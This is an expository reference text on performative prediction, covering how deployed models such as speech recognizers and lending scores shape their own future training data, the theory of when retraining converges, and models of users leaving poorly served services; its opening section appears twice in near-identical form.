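# Learners whose data depends on their own past performance

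## How a model's past performance shapes the data it gets next

How well a predictive model performs affects the data used to train its next version. Engineers build these models from examples, such as recordings paired with transcripts, loan applications paired with repayments, or searches paired with clicks. Once a model is in public use, some people stop using it and others change how they behave in response to it. The organisation behind the model then trains the next version on the resulting data. The standard theory of machine learning, by contrast, treats the source of the examples as fixed.

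The worry that predictions can change what they predict is older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it forecast. Machine-learning researchers took it up seriously only around 2018 to 2020, when they began to model mathematically how a model influences its own data.

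Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give the example of a speech recognizer that has millions of users and high overall accuracy but makes many more mistakes with minority accents. Speakers whose words it often gets wrong become discouraged and quit. The developer then trains the next version on fewer voices like theirs, and that version may work even worse for the remaining speakers with those accents. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that the developer may not notice, because the new data come from the people who stayed.

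Parts of this account have good evidence. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 speech recognizers from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of English recordings and compared a standard accent in each set with the accent that fared worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points of word error rate, roughly the share of words a recognizer gets wrong. It narrowed significantly over the years in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those two it widened again with the latest releases. A persistent gap like this would result if poorly served users left and so supplied less training data, but it could also have other causes. Metzger and colleagues blame standard benchmarks, which seldom test minority accents, and their study compares systems from eight developers rather than following one system as it is retrained on data from its own users.

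In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in four parts of the United States about what they do when a speech recognizer fails. The most common answer was repeating themselves (82.8%), and 49.8% said they stop using the technology. All the participants reported using voice technology regularly, so some of them presumably meant that they give up for the moment. People who had quit for good were also less likely to be in the sample, so I would not read the 49.8% as a quitting rate.

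## How a model's past performance shapes the data it gets next

Engineers build predictive models from examples, such as recordings paired with transcripts, loan applications paired with repayments, or searches paired with clicks. The standard theory of machine learning treats the source of those examples as fixed. Once a model is in public use, though, some people respond to it by leaving and others by changing how they behave. The organisation behind the model trains the next version on the resulting data, so how well the model worked in the past affects what data it gets next.

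Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry that a prediction can change what it predicts to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy. Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in earnest around 2018 to 2020, when they began to include a model's influence on its own data in their mathematics.

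Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give the example of a speech recognizer with millions of users and high overall accuracy that makes many more mistakes with minority accents. Speakers whose words it often gets wrong become discouraged and quit. The developer then trains the next version on fewer voices like theirs, and that version may serve the remaining speakers with those accents even worse. As Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, the developer may not notice, because the new data come from the people who stayed.

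Evidence supports parts of this account. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 recognizers from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of English recordings and compared a standard accent in each set with the accent that fared worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points of word error rate, roughly the share of words a recognizer gets wrong. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases. Departing users could produce a persistent gap like this, but so could other causes. Metzger and colleagues blame standard benchmarks, which seldom test minority accents. Their study also compares systems from eight developers rather than following one system as it is retrained on data from its own users.

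*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in four parts of the United States about what they do when a speech recognizer fails them. The most common answer was repeating themselves (82.8%), and 49.8% said they stop using the technology. The second figure probably isn't the share who quit for good, because all the participants reported using voice technology regularly. Some presumably meant that they give up for the moment, and people who had quit for good were less likely to be in the sample. 75.5% said they would give voice samples to improve the systems, so unwillingness to supply data does not seem to be the obstacle.

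### Terms

Here, a *learner* is a model together with the organisation that trains, deploys and retrains it. *Loss* measures how bad one prediction error is, such as a misheard word or an unforeseen loan default, and *risk* is the average loss over a population. This average can hide a high error rate in a small group. If 95% of users get a 5% error rate and the other 5% get 40%, the overall error rate is 6.75%, and an engineer who watches only that number would think the product is decent.

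*Retraining*, which the mathematical literature calls repeated risk minimization, means repeatedly fitting a new model to the data gathered while the previous one was deployed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a two-step cycle in which the organisation fits a model, then deploying it shifts the data. The shift leaves the model slightly wrong, so the organisation needs to fit it again.

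Each fit is a *best response*, the choice that is best for one party given what the others are currently doing. A speaker who goes back to typing because dictation keeps failing is also making a best response. Neither party has to look ahead, and the learner is fitted to the current data even though its next release will change them.

An *equilibrium*, or fixed point, is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged, so the users and the model stay the same from round to round. It is *stable* if small disturbances stay small. An equilibrium can be stable without serving anyone well. For example, a speech recognizer can be in a stable equilibrium even though every speaker of some dialect has stopped using it.

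### From performance to data

Performance affects the next round's data through who takes part, how people respond, and what the learner records.

*Participation* is whether, and how much, a person or group uses a service and so supplies data to it. The idea also applies outside products. Pagan and colleagues describe a college whose low admission rate for one group discourages that group from applying the next year. They also simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one less interested in a particular item than the other. Users who were not recommended the item left, and new users joined in proportion to the current size of each group. The less interested group fell from 504 members to 89 and stayed there. This result depends on the rules they invented for leaving and joining. Theorists model leaving with a retention function, which gives the share of a group's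 users who stay at each level of risk.

People who stay may also change. In the lending example that Kehrenberg and colleagues use, customers who know that a model is scoring them alter their payment patterns to look safer, which changes the model's inputs. The bank also charges more to customers with a high predicted risk, and the higher rate changes the outcome itself by making default more likely. A change in the inputs doesn't always reflect a real improvement. A student who studies harder is better prepared for college, but one who drills for the admission test may only get a better score. The theory represents all these responses with a single rule, the distribution map, which links each possible model to the data that follow its deployment.

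Records can be unrepresentative even when nobody's behaviour changes. An employer sees the job performance only of candidates it hired, a lender sees repayment only from borrowers it approved, and a police force records crime where it patrols. Statisticians call such records selective labels. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (Rodemann and Bailie, 2025) makes the same distinction in general terms, between a model that alters the population and an algorithm that alters only the sample it is fitted to.

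Data can also be plentiful but poor. Howard University, announcing a speech dataset built with Google Research, reported that natural African American English is scarce in speech data because Black users have learned to change their voices for recognizers. Liang and Wassink heard the same from their participants. "I put on my white voice when I use it," said one on the Gulf Coast. Because these users adapt to the recognizer, the developer's recordings don't show how they normally talk.

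The distinction matters most for remedies. Howard University and Google collected 600 hours of speech from 32 states without relying on product users. Those recordings can make up for data lost when speakers stopped using a product or disguised their accents. By contrast, a bank can find out how its high-rate borrowers would have fared at a lower rate only by offering some of them that rate.

### Loops that reinforce, loops that correct, and drift

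In a *self-reinforcing* loop, a change in performance leads to a further change in the same direction, as when the recognizer loses speakers and then works less well for them. In a *self-correcting* loop, the change leads to one in the opposite direction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast video recommendations, where displaying a video prominently makes the predicted click more likely, with traffic forecasts, where drivers fill a road because it was forecast to be empty.

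When people act on a model's prediction, their actions can make the model look right or wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes two hospital examples. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies. In the second, a model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient is not readmitted. Judged on outcomes alone, the mortality model looks right and the readmission model looks wrong, even though the readmission model helped the patient. Retraining either model on such outcomes without recording what the staff did would teach it the wrong lesson.

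Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Populations age, slang evolves, and people buy phones with better microphones. This ordinary drift can look just like the effects of a feedback loop. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that standard drift detectors register a change without identifying whether the model caused it, and proposes a detector for drift that the model causes. The surer way to separate the two is to see how the same population's data change under a different model, or under none.

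### A worked example

In this invented example, a speech service has 1,000 potential users who speak some dialect. If n of them use the service in one round, the next model's error rate for that dialect is 5/√n, capped at 1, and the number of users in the next round is 1000 × (1 − error rate). More users provide more data, which lowers the error rate and so keeps more users.

| Users at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In the long run |
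|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | 38 | 186 | 634 | about 826 |
| 30 | 87 | 464 | 768 | about 826 |

One extra user at the start can determine whether a service reaches most of the group or nobody, even when the algorithm and the people are the same.

At an equilibrium, the next round has the same number of users as this one, so n = 1000 × (1 − 5/√n). This equation has two positive solutions, near 26.4 and near 826. Zero is also an equilibrium, because with no users the error rate is at its cap and nobody joins.

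An equilibrium is stable when the slope of the update there is smaller than 1 in size and unstable when it is larger. The slope is the number of users the next round gains for each user added to this one, which here is 2500/n^1.5. At 826 users the slope is about 0.11, so the equilibrium is stable, and a surplus of ten users shrinks to about one in the next round and almost none in the round after. At 26.4 the slope is about 18, so the equilibrium is unstable. A shortfall of a third of a user grows to six or seven in the next round, and the round after that leaves the service with no users. With several groups, the slopes for every pair of groups form a matrix, and Hashimoto and colleagues treat the equilibrium as stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues (its stretching factors) are below 1 in size.

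The loop is self-reinforcing at 826 too, since extra users still bring in more users, but too few to cause runaway growth. Pagan and colleagues warn against equating reinforcement with instability for this reason. Self-correcting loops can also be unstable. If drivers overreact to a traffic forecast so that ten cars too many on a road become fifteen too few the next day, the slope is −1.5 and the swings grow.

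The upper equilibrium also depends on the number of potential users. If that number falls from 1,000 to below about 169 and nothing else changes, the equilibrium disappears, and the service dies out however many people try it on the first day.

How far the example carries over depends largely on the learning curve, and real curves can be flatter than 5/√n. *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription* (2025) fitted a curve for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, using about 40 hours of annotated music. According to *TRIDENT* (2025), the fitted curve has word error falling with the amount of data to the power −0.269. Halving the error then takes about 13 times the data, compared with four times for the invented curve. If the example used that exponent, scaled to give the same error at 826 users, the tipping point would drop to between one and two users and the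 trap would almost disappear. This extrapolates far from one corpus of songs, and those recognizers started from a model already trained on a great deal of other speech. Still, it shows that the trap depends on a curve that is steep when data are scarce.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced Whisper, found diminishing returns as training audio increased from 54,000 to 680,000 hours. A model trained on that much data should therefore lose little overall accuracy when a few users leave, but its accuracy on a small dialect may fall more.

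### What each kind of evidence can test

In this loop, a model's performance affects how people behave, their behaviour affects what data is recorded, and that data affects the next model's performance. Few studies observe all three effects at once.

Mathematical results assume a form for each link and derive where retraining ends up. For example, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that the model does not influence some part of what it predicts, such as an item's intrinsic quality, and uses this to explain why retraining settles even when the model's influence is strong. Proving such a theorem does not establish whether a given market or user base fits its assumptions. Economic models, which add prices, rivals, and people's reasons for contributing or withholding data, have the same limitation.

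Simulations on real datasets usually rely on assumptions about how people respond, but they can test how real data affects a model's performance. They also let researchers switch retraining off. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) compares each recommendation algorithm with a copy trained only once, at the start, and attributes the difference to the feedback loop. If 40% of venues went unvisited with retraining and 30% without it (invented figures), the loop would account for a quarter of the unvisited venues.

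Controlled experiments can isolate a single link among real users or in a working product. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) held a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of data it used. More data on rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic they studied, improved the results. Testing the next link, whether better results would draw searchers away from a larger rival, requires an experiment on the searchers.

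Records from deployed systems can cover the whole feedback loop and involve people who had something at stake. But they mix the loop's effects with those of drift, product changes and competitors' actions, and they rarely include a comparison in which the company did not retrain the model. They also usually omit people who stopped using the system.

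## Theory: retraining on people who respond to the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed, and most of the mathematics of this feedback loop builds on its framework. The framework requires only a distribution map, written D(θ) for a model with parameters θ, and leaves open why people respond to the model.

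The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its deployment produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it has produced, so a learner that retrains on those data gets the same model back. A learner can check stability by refitting on its own records and seeing whether the model changes. Checking optimality is harder because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, the records don't show how a different model would have done after deployment.

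### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X equals +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the coin then lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's bias without the forecast's influence and ε is the strength of that influence. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

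For example, suppose heads means that a borrower repays a loan, and X is +1 for applicants with good prospects and −1 for those with poor prospects. Applicants with high scores get lower interest rates, which makes repayment easier. Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25.

The best fit matches the repayment rates in the latest data, so retraining follows θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t). Starting from 0, θ moves to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, and converges to the stable point μ/(1 − ε), about 0.267. The performative risk is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4.

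| θ | Good prospects: forecast, then actual | Poor prospects: forecast, then actual | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 50%, 70% | 50%, 30% | 0.250 |
| 0.2 (after one retraining) | 70%, 75% | 30%, 25% | 0.190 |
| 0.267 (stable) | 76.7%, 76.7% | 23.3%, 23.3% | 0.179 |
| 0.4 (optimal) | 90%, 80% | 10%, 20% | 0.170 |

The optimal model has lower risk than the stable model, even though only the stable model's forecasts come true exactly. Its exaggerated forecasts make both groups' outcomes more certain, which lowers the squared error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. On unchanged data, moving θ from 0.267 to 0.4 would raise the risk from 0.179 to 0.197, but the resulting change in the borrowers brings it down to 0.170.

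"Optimal" here refers only to the learner's loss. Applicants with poor prospects repay 30% of the time when the lender gives everyone the same forecast, 23.3% under the stable model and 20% under the optimal one.

A stable model can also be the worst available. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasts can match the observed frequencies perfectly and still have the highest performative risk of any candidate. This happens with the coin if μ = 0, ε = 0.75 and θ can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round and settles at 0, where the model correctly forecasts 50% for everyone and has a risk of 0.25, the maximum. At θ = 0.5, the model forecasts certain repayment for one group and certain default for the other, 87.5% of each group do as forecast, and the risk is only 0.125. Few people would prefer that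 model, though, because X had no bearing on repayment until the lender began to act on it.

### Why retraining settles when responses are weak

In the first version of the coin, each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining behaves similarly in general under these conditions:

- The loss is *γ-strongly convex*. As a function of the parameters it curves upwards like a bowl, and its slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance.
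- The loss is *β-smooth*. Changing a data point by one unit changes that slope by at most β, and so does changing the parameters by one unit.
- The distribution map is *ε-sensitive*. Changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance over which one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

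If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

To see why, take two models A and B that are a distance r apart, and deploy each. By sensitivity, the data they produce differ by at most εr. Now refit to each set of data and call the results A′ and B′. At A′ the average slope of the loss on A's data is zero, because A′ is at the bottom of that bowl. On B's data the slope at the same point may not be zero, but smoothness limits it to βεr. Strong convexity makes the slope steepen by at least γ for every unit of distance from the bottom, so a point with a slope of at most βεr must lie within βεr/γ of the bottom, which is B′. (The full proof also handles models at the edge of the permitted range.)

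One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, the update is a *contraction*, and Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged. If B is that model, each round moves A closer to it.

The coin has β = γ = 2, so ρ = 0.25 and two rounds remove about 94% of the initial error. At ρ = 0.9 it can take seven rounds to halve the error, and at ρ = 0.99 it can take 69. These figures are for a learner that sees the whole distribution each round. Perdomo and colleagues also cover finite samples, but the amount of data required for their result grows exponentially with the number of features.

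Stable and optimal models also provably lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For the coin, the actual gap is 0.133 and the bound is 0.5, which is not very reassuring on a scale from 0 to 1. The version of the coin where retraining settles on the worst model also satisfies the convergence theorem, with ρ = 0.75, so convergence alone doesn't show that the learner has found a good model.

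### Cutoffs and endless alternation

Without any one of the three conditions, retraining can fail to converge. Perdomo and colleagues give an example without strong convexity that fails however weakly the outcome responds to the model. The parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ, and the loss is the outcome times the new parameter, up to a constant. If θ starts slightly above zero, the outcome is slightly positive and the best fit is −1. That model produces a negative outcome, so the next best fit is +1, and retraining alternates between the two values forever. Because the loss has no curvature, a tiny change in the data can move the best fit from one end of the range to the other.

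Sensitivity fails when people act on a prediction only if it crosses a cutoff. In another of their examples, the model is a single forecast θ between 0 and 1, the loss is the squared error, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Suppose, for illustration, that θ is a student's predicted chance of dropping out. The school helps everyone with a prediction of at least ½, the help always works, and everyone drops out without it. If the model forecasts 0, nobody gets help and everyone drops out. The retrained model then forecasts 1, so everyone gets help and stays. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and each forecast has the maximum loss of 1. A constant forecast of ½ would have a loss of ¼.

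This example has no stable model. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and independently Herbert Simon, showed that some published forecast will come true as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate Simon's argument by plotting the outcome against the forecast in a square and drawing the diagonal on which the two are equal. A line drawn from the left side to the right without lifting the pencil has to touch the diagonal. At a cutoff the outcome jumps, so the pencil has to leave the paper and the line can miss the diagonal.

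Cutoffs are common in schools and hospitals. In Wisconsin's public schools, students qualify for extra help if their predicted probability of graduating is below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence that the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

### Populations with a memory

A distribution map depends only on the current model, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data whatever happened in between. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces it with a transition map, in which the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. Loan applicants, for example, start each round with the finances they built up under the bank's earlier criteria. Some groups may also learn late that the criteria have changed, and still be responding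 to the previous model while others respond to the current one. In a simpler variant, a fixed fraction of the population adapts each round, and the influence of old models fades gradually.

An equilibrium is now a model together with a distribution, where the model is the best fit to the distribution and the distribution does not change while that model is deployed.

Memory makes convergence harder. In a counterexample by Brown and colleagues, the data consist of a single number d, whose next value is 1 + εd + εθ, and the best fit is d itself. Since θ is a copy of the last d, each round of retraining takes θ to 1 + 2εθ, which settles only if ε is below 1/2. If the data responded only to θ, any ε below 1 would be enough. At ε = 0.4, θ settles at 5, but at ε = 0.6 it grows without limit (1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on). Brown and colleagues prove that, in general, retraining converges if ε/(1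 − ε) < γ/β, where ε now limits the influence of the old data as well as that of the model. In their credit simulation, strong responses made retraining cycle.

A learner can also wait until the population has adapted to each model before retraining. In the example with late groups, this takes fewer refits than retraining every round, and about as many rounds. Waiting doesn't relax the condition on ε in the counterexample, where a learner that waits also diverges at ε = 0.6.

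The best model in this setting is the one with the lowest loss after the population has fully adapted to it. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that this definition covers only learners that deploy one model and keep it. A learner could in principle do better by planning a sequence of models, as in reinforcement learning.

### Strong responses make a stable model hard to find

When ρ is above 1, a stable model still exists under mild conditions, as long as the response has no jumps, but retraining may not reach it. Until 2026, nobody knew whether another method could always find one quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that in general there is probably no such method. Finding even an approximately stable model is *PPAD-hard* once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution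 but for which nobody knows a fast general method. The best-known of these problems is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for the whole class.

The proof recasts other hard problems as retraining problems. A continuous rule T that sends each point of a region to a point of the same region must leave some point where it is, and finding that point is hard in general when the region has many dimensions. If a population responds to a model x with the outcome (1 − λ)x + λT(x), and the loss is squared, then the best fit is the outcome itself, so a model is stable exactly when x = T(x). A small enough λ brings ρ as close to 1 as one likes, but the learner then has to locate the stable point more precisely.

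The difficulty remains even when the loss is quadratic and the response is linear. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any method that repeatedly refits to the data from deployed models needs exponentially many refits in the worst case. Both results concern worst cases with many parameters. With one parameter and a continuous response, a learner can find a stable model by repeatedly halving the range it searches. The proof also gives no evidence that real borrowers or students respond in such contrived ways.

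### Mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo's February paper avoids the obstacle by letting the learner keep several models and draw one at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled data the mixture produced. For convex, bounded losses, the learner can always find a mixture arbitrarily close to stable, however people respond, even with cutoffs or a ρ far above 1.

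The proof relies on *regret*, the total loss of a learner's successive models minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. With standard online algorithms, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, even against an opponent who chooses each data point after seeing the current model. A population that responds to the model can't be worse than such an opponent. Regret divided by T is the best single model's average advantage per round, so this advantage shrinks towards zero. The learner sees only samples, but the sampling errors have mean zero given everything that came before, so they cancel on average. A mixture that gives all T models equal weight is therefore stable to within Regret/T.

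In the school example, mixing the two forecasts 0 and 1 would not work, because the mixture has a loss of 1, while a constant forecast of 1/2 would have had a loss of 1/4 on the same outcomes. The learner has to refit to all the data since the start, not just the latest round. Its forecasts then run 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. The loss of the mixture approaches 1/4, which no single forecast can beat on the pooled outcomes.

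With convex losses, the remaining advantage shrinks as 1/√T, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many deployments. With strongly convex losses, the rate is close to 1/T. Either rate may be too slow in practice, since a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo address this in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (September 2026) with an algorithm that needs about d log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the accuracy sought, not the sensitivity. The algorithm keeps a region of candidate models, deploys one of them, and uses the slope of the loss on the resulting data to cut away a large part of the region.

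For 10 parameters and an accuracy of 0.001, d log(1/ε) is about 70, while the 1/√T rate would require about a million deployments, ignoring constants in both cases. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better than d log(1/ε) when ε is at most 1/d. But this number grows with d, so a network with millions of parameters would need millions of deployments, and neural networks don't have convex losses anyway.

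If ρ is at most 1, the learner doesn't need to randomise, because Farina and Perdomo show that averaging the parameters of the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model. This works even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining can fail, and the number of deployments needed stays bounded as ρ approaches 1. Mixtures therefore cover cases both within and beyond the 2020 theorem.

### When a weak signal is enough

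In July, Hardt considered a single model and assumed more about the response. In the simplest case, the average outcome for an item is a·s + b·f, where s is a signal that the model doesn't influence, such as a video's quality, f is the model's prediction, and b is the strength of the feedback. If the learner minimises squared error plus a penalty λ on large predictions, its next prediction is (a·s + b·f)/(1 + λ). Retraining converges whenever |b| < 1 + λ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge for any feedback strength. Engineers normally add such penalties to keep a model from fitting noise.

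The predictions settle at a/(1 + λ − b) times the signal. If a = 1, b = 3 and λ = 6, a video with a quality of 1 gets a prediction of 0.25 and an actual watch time of 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75, both measured relative to the average video. The actual watch time is seven times the prediction. The model ranks videos correctly, but its predictions are far off. Hardt accepts this limitation and claims only that retraining recovers the direction of the signal.

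Without the penalty, the stable model in this example is −0.5 times the signal. It predicts the least watch time for the best videos, the platform hides them, and the predictions come true. The penalty gives a useful ranking because it keeps the learner away from this model. Anagnostides and colleagues object that stronger penalties can eliminate meaningful equilibria. Losing the equilibrium in this example does no harm, but a lender that needs accurate default probabilities has more reason to worry. In Hardt's model, the lender could work out b from three successive models and correct the scale, even if b differs between kinds of borrower, as long as b doesn't change over time.

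If only the ranking matters, the learner can instead rescale its predictions to the same overall size after every round. This recovers the signal's direction for any positive b from almost any starting point, though more slowly as b grows relative to a.

Feedback that varies between items can change their ranking. Without a penalty, an item with a signal of 1 and no feedback settles at 1, while one with a signal of 0.8 and feedback of 0.5 settles at 1.6 and ranks above it. A penalty of 2 restores the order in this case (0.333 against 0.32), but stronger feedback on the second item would require a larger one. Hardt also assumes that every kind of item or person stays in the data, however rare it becomes, which fails when every member of a group has left.

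The same reasoning applies to language models trained partly on their own output. Suppose 10% of each round's training text is fresh human writing and the latest model generated the rest. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10% a round, reaching a tenth of its original size in about 22 rounds. If the developer adds text in the same proportions but also keeps everything from earlier rounds, the gap shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1, so reaching a tenth takes on the order of ten billion rounds.

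### When part of the drift comes from outside

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, account for drift that the model doesn't cause by assuming that a share α of each round's data comes from an outside source and the rest from D(θ). A round of retraining then multiplies the model's distance to the current stable point by at most (1 − α)ρ. With ρ = 1.5 and α = 0.4, this factor is 0.9, so each round moves the model closer to that point, whereas without the outside data retraining might have diverged.

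An outside source that never changes works much like Hardt's stable signal. If the source changes, the stable point moves and the learner has to keep tracking it. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total excess risk over all rounds is at most a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance the stable point travels. Their simulation of borrowers fits this pattern, with a larger outside share reducing the excess risk when the outside source was fixed and increasing it when the source jumped at random.

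### From a sample to everyone

Learners often try a model on some people before using it on everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what such a trial can establish when people inside and outside it respond to the model. In one example, the German employment service tests a model of long-term unemployment in Bavaria, sends the people with the highest predicted risk to job training, and wants to know how large the model's errors would be nationwide. In the worst case, the people in the trial do what the model predicted and everyone else does the opposite. Retraining on the trial data then makes the model appear more accurate while its predictions for the rest of the country get worse.

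The upper bounds on the error grow with the share of people in the sample whose data changed. A job centre that helps more of its clients therefore has a weaker guarantee of how well its model will do on new clients. The bounds are also lower for the original model than for any retrained version, although the later rounds are still useful for estimating how many people respond.

To illustrate the size of these bounds, Rodemann and colleagues used the records of 60,147 Germans who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (3%) had a change in at least one recorded feature. With 95% confidence, the model's error on the original population exceeds its error on the changed sample by at most about 0.30 in log loss, and 0.29 of that comes from the 3% whose features changed. A forecast of 50% for everyone has a log loss of 0.69, so the bound is loose. The exercise didn't use records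 of real predictions, so the changes are only a stand-in for responses to a model.

### What a stable mixture promises the people it predicts

The stability of a mixture is mainly useful to the learner. Switching to any single model would not have lowered the average loss on the data that the learner's models produced, so the learner has no reason to retrain based on those data.

The students in the school example benefit much less. About half the models in the stable mixture forecast a dropout probability of exactly ½, which gets a student help, and the rest forecast slightly less, which does not. Half the students therefore drop out, although help would have prevented every dropout. A model that forecast dropout for everyone would have kept all the students in school, but it would have had the worst possible loss.

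Farina and Perdomo note that students respond to the prediction from the model drawn for them, not to the mixture as a whole. Which students get help therefore depends on chance, and two identical students can have different outcomes. Stability also concerns only the average over everyone, so errors can still be large for a small group.

Farina and Perdomo present their result as an explanation of why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops. That is fair if a runaway loop means that a learner keeps retraining because its model doesn't fit the latest data. But the pooled data contain only people who still use the service, so they no longer include the errors that drove others away.

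## Theory: users who leave when the model serves them badly

To model departures, Hashimoto and colleagues track how many people each group has in the data and assume that the people themselves don't change. If group k has λ_k users in one round, then in the next it has

λ_k(t+1) = λ_k(t) · ν(R_k) + b_k

users, where R_k is the group's risk under the current model, ν is the retention function and b_k is the number of newcomers. A group of 1,000 that keeps 70% of its users and gains 200 newcomers has 900 in the next round. The learner then refits to everyone present. Hashimoto and colleagues use the term *representation disparity* for a small group's high risk behind a low average, and *disparity amplification* for its growth over rounds of retraining.

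### Two groups and one setting

The simplest example has two groups that want different values of a single number θ. This could be a voice assistant's speaking speed, which one group wants at 1 and the other at −1. A user's loss is the squared distance between θ and the speed they want, and the retention function is exp(−risk). The learner can't distinguish the groups, so it sets one speed for everyone. The best fit is the average of the speeds its current users want.

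If the groups are equal, θ is 0, both groups have a risk of 1, and 1/e of each group (about 37%) stays. With 1,000 newcomers to each group per round, both settle at 1000/(1 − 1/e), or about 1,582 users.

Suppose the group at 1 is larger than that by a small fraction δ, and the other group is smaller by the same fraction. The best fit moves to θ = δ. The larger group's risk falls to (1 − δ)², or about 1 − 2δ, so its retention rises to about (1 + 2δ)/e. The group has 1 + δ times its usual members and retains about 1 + 2δ times the usual share, so about 1 + 3δ times the usual number stay. Stayers normally make up 1/e of the group and the number of newcomers is unchanged, so in the next round the group exceeds its usual size by a fraction of about 3δ/e, or 1.10δ. The other group's shortfall grows by the same factor. The equal split is unstable, and a small imbalance doubles about every seven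 rounds.

The table follows the full equation from a split of 55% to 45%.

| Round | Larger group | Smaller group | Smaller group's share | Smaller group's retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,740 | 1,424 | 45% | 30% |
| 10 | 2,157 | 1,287 | 37% | 21% |
| 20 | 3,675 | 1,118 | 23% | 10% |
| 30 | 7,874 | 1,049 | 12% | 4% |
| Long run | grows without limit | about 1,019 | approaches 0 | 2% |

The smaller group never disappears, because 1,000 of its members try the service every round. But 98% of them leave, while almost everyone in the larger group stays. A developer who tracked only sign-ups would see equal interest from both groups throughout.

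Hashimoto and colleagues work out only this case. The extension to other levels of impatience is this reference's own calculation. If retention is exp(−c × risk), the same steps give a multiplier of (1 + 2c)exp(−c), which peaks at about 1.21 when c is 0.5 and falls below 1 once c exceeds about 1.26. Beyond that point the even split is stable. Fewer than 29% of users stay each round, so most of the data comes from newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from each group and pull the groups back toward equal size.

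Even then, it withstands only limited disturbances. At c = 2 the multiplier is 0.68, but there is also an unstable equilibrium where the smaller group has about 17% of the users. If the smaller group's share falls much below that, the larger group takes over as before.

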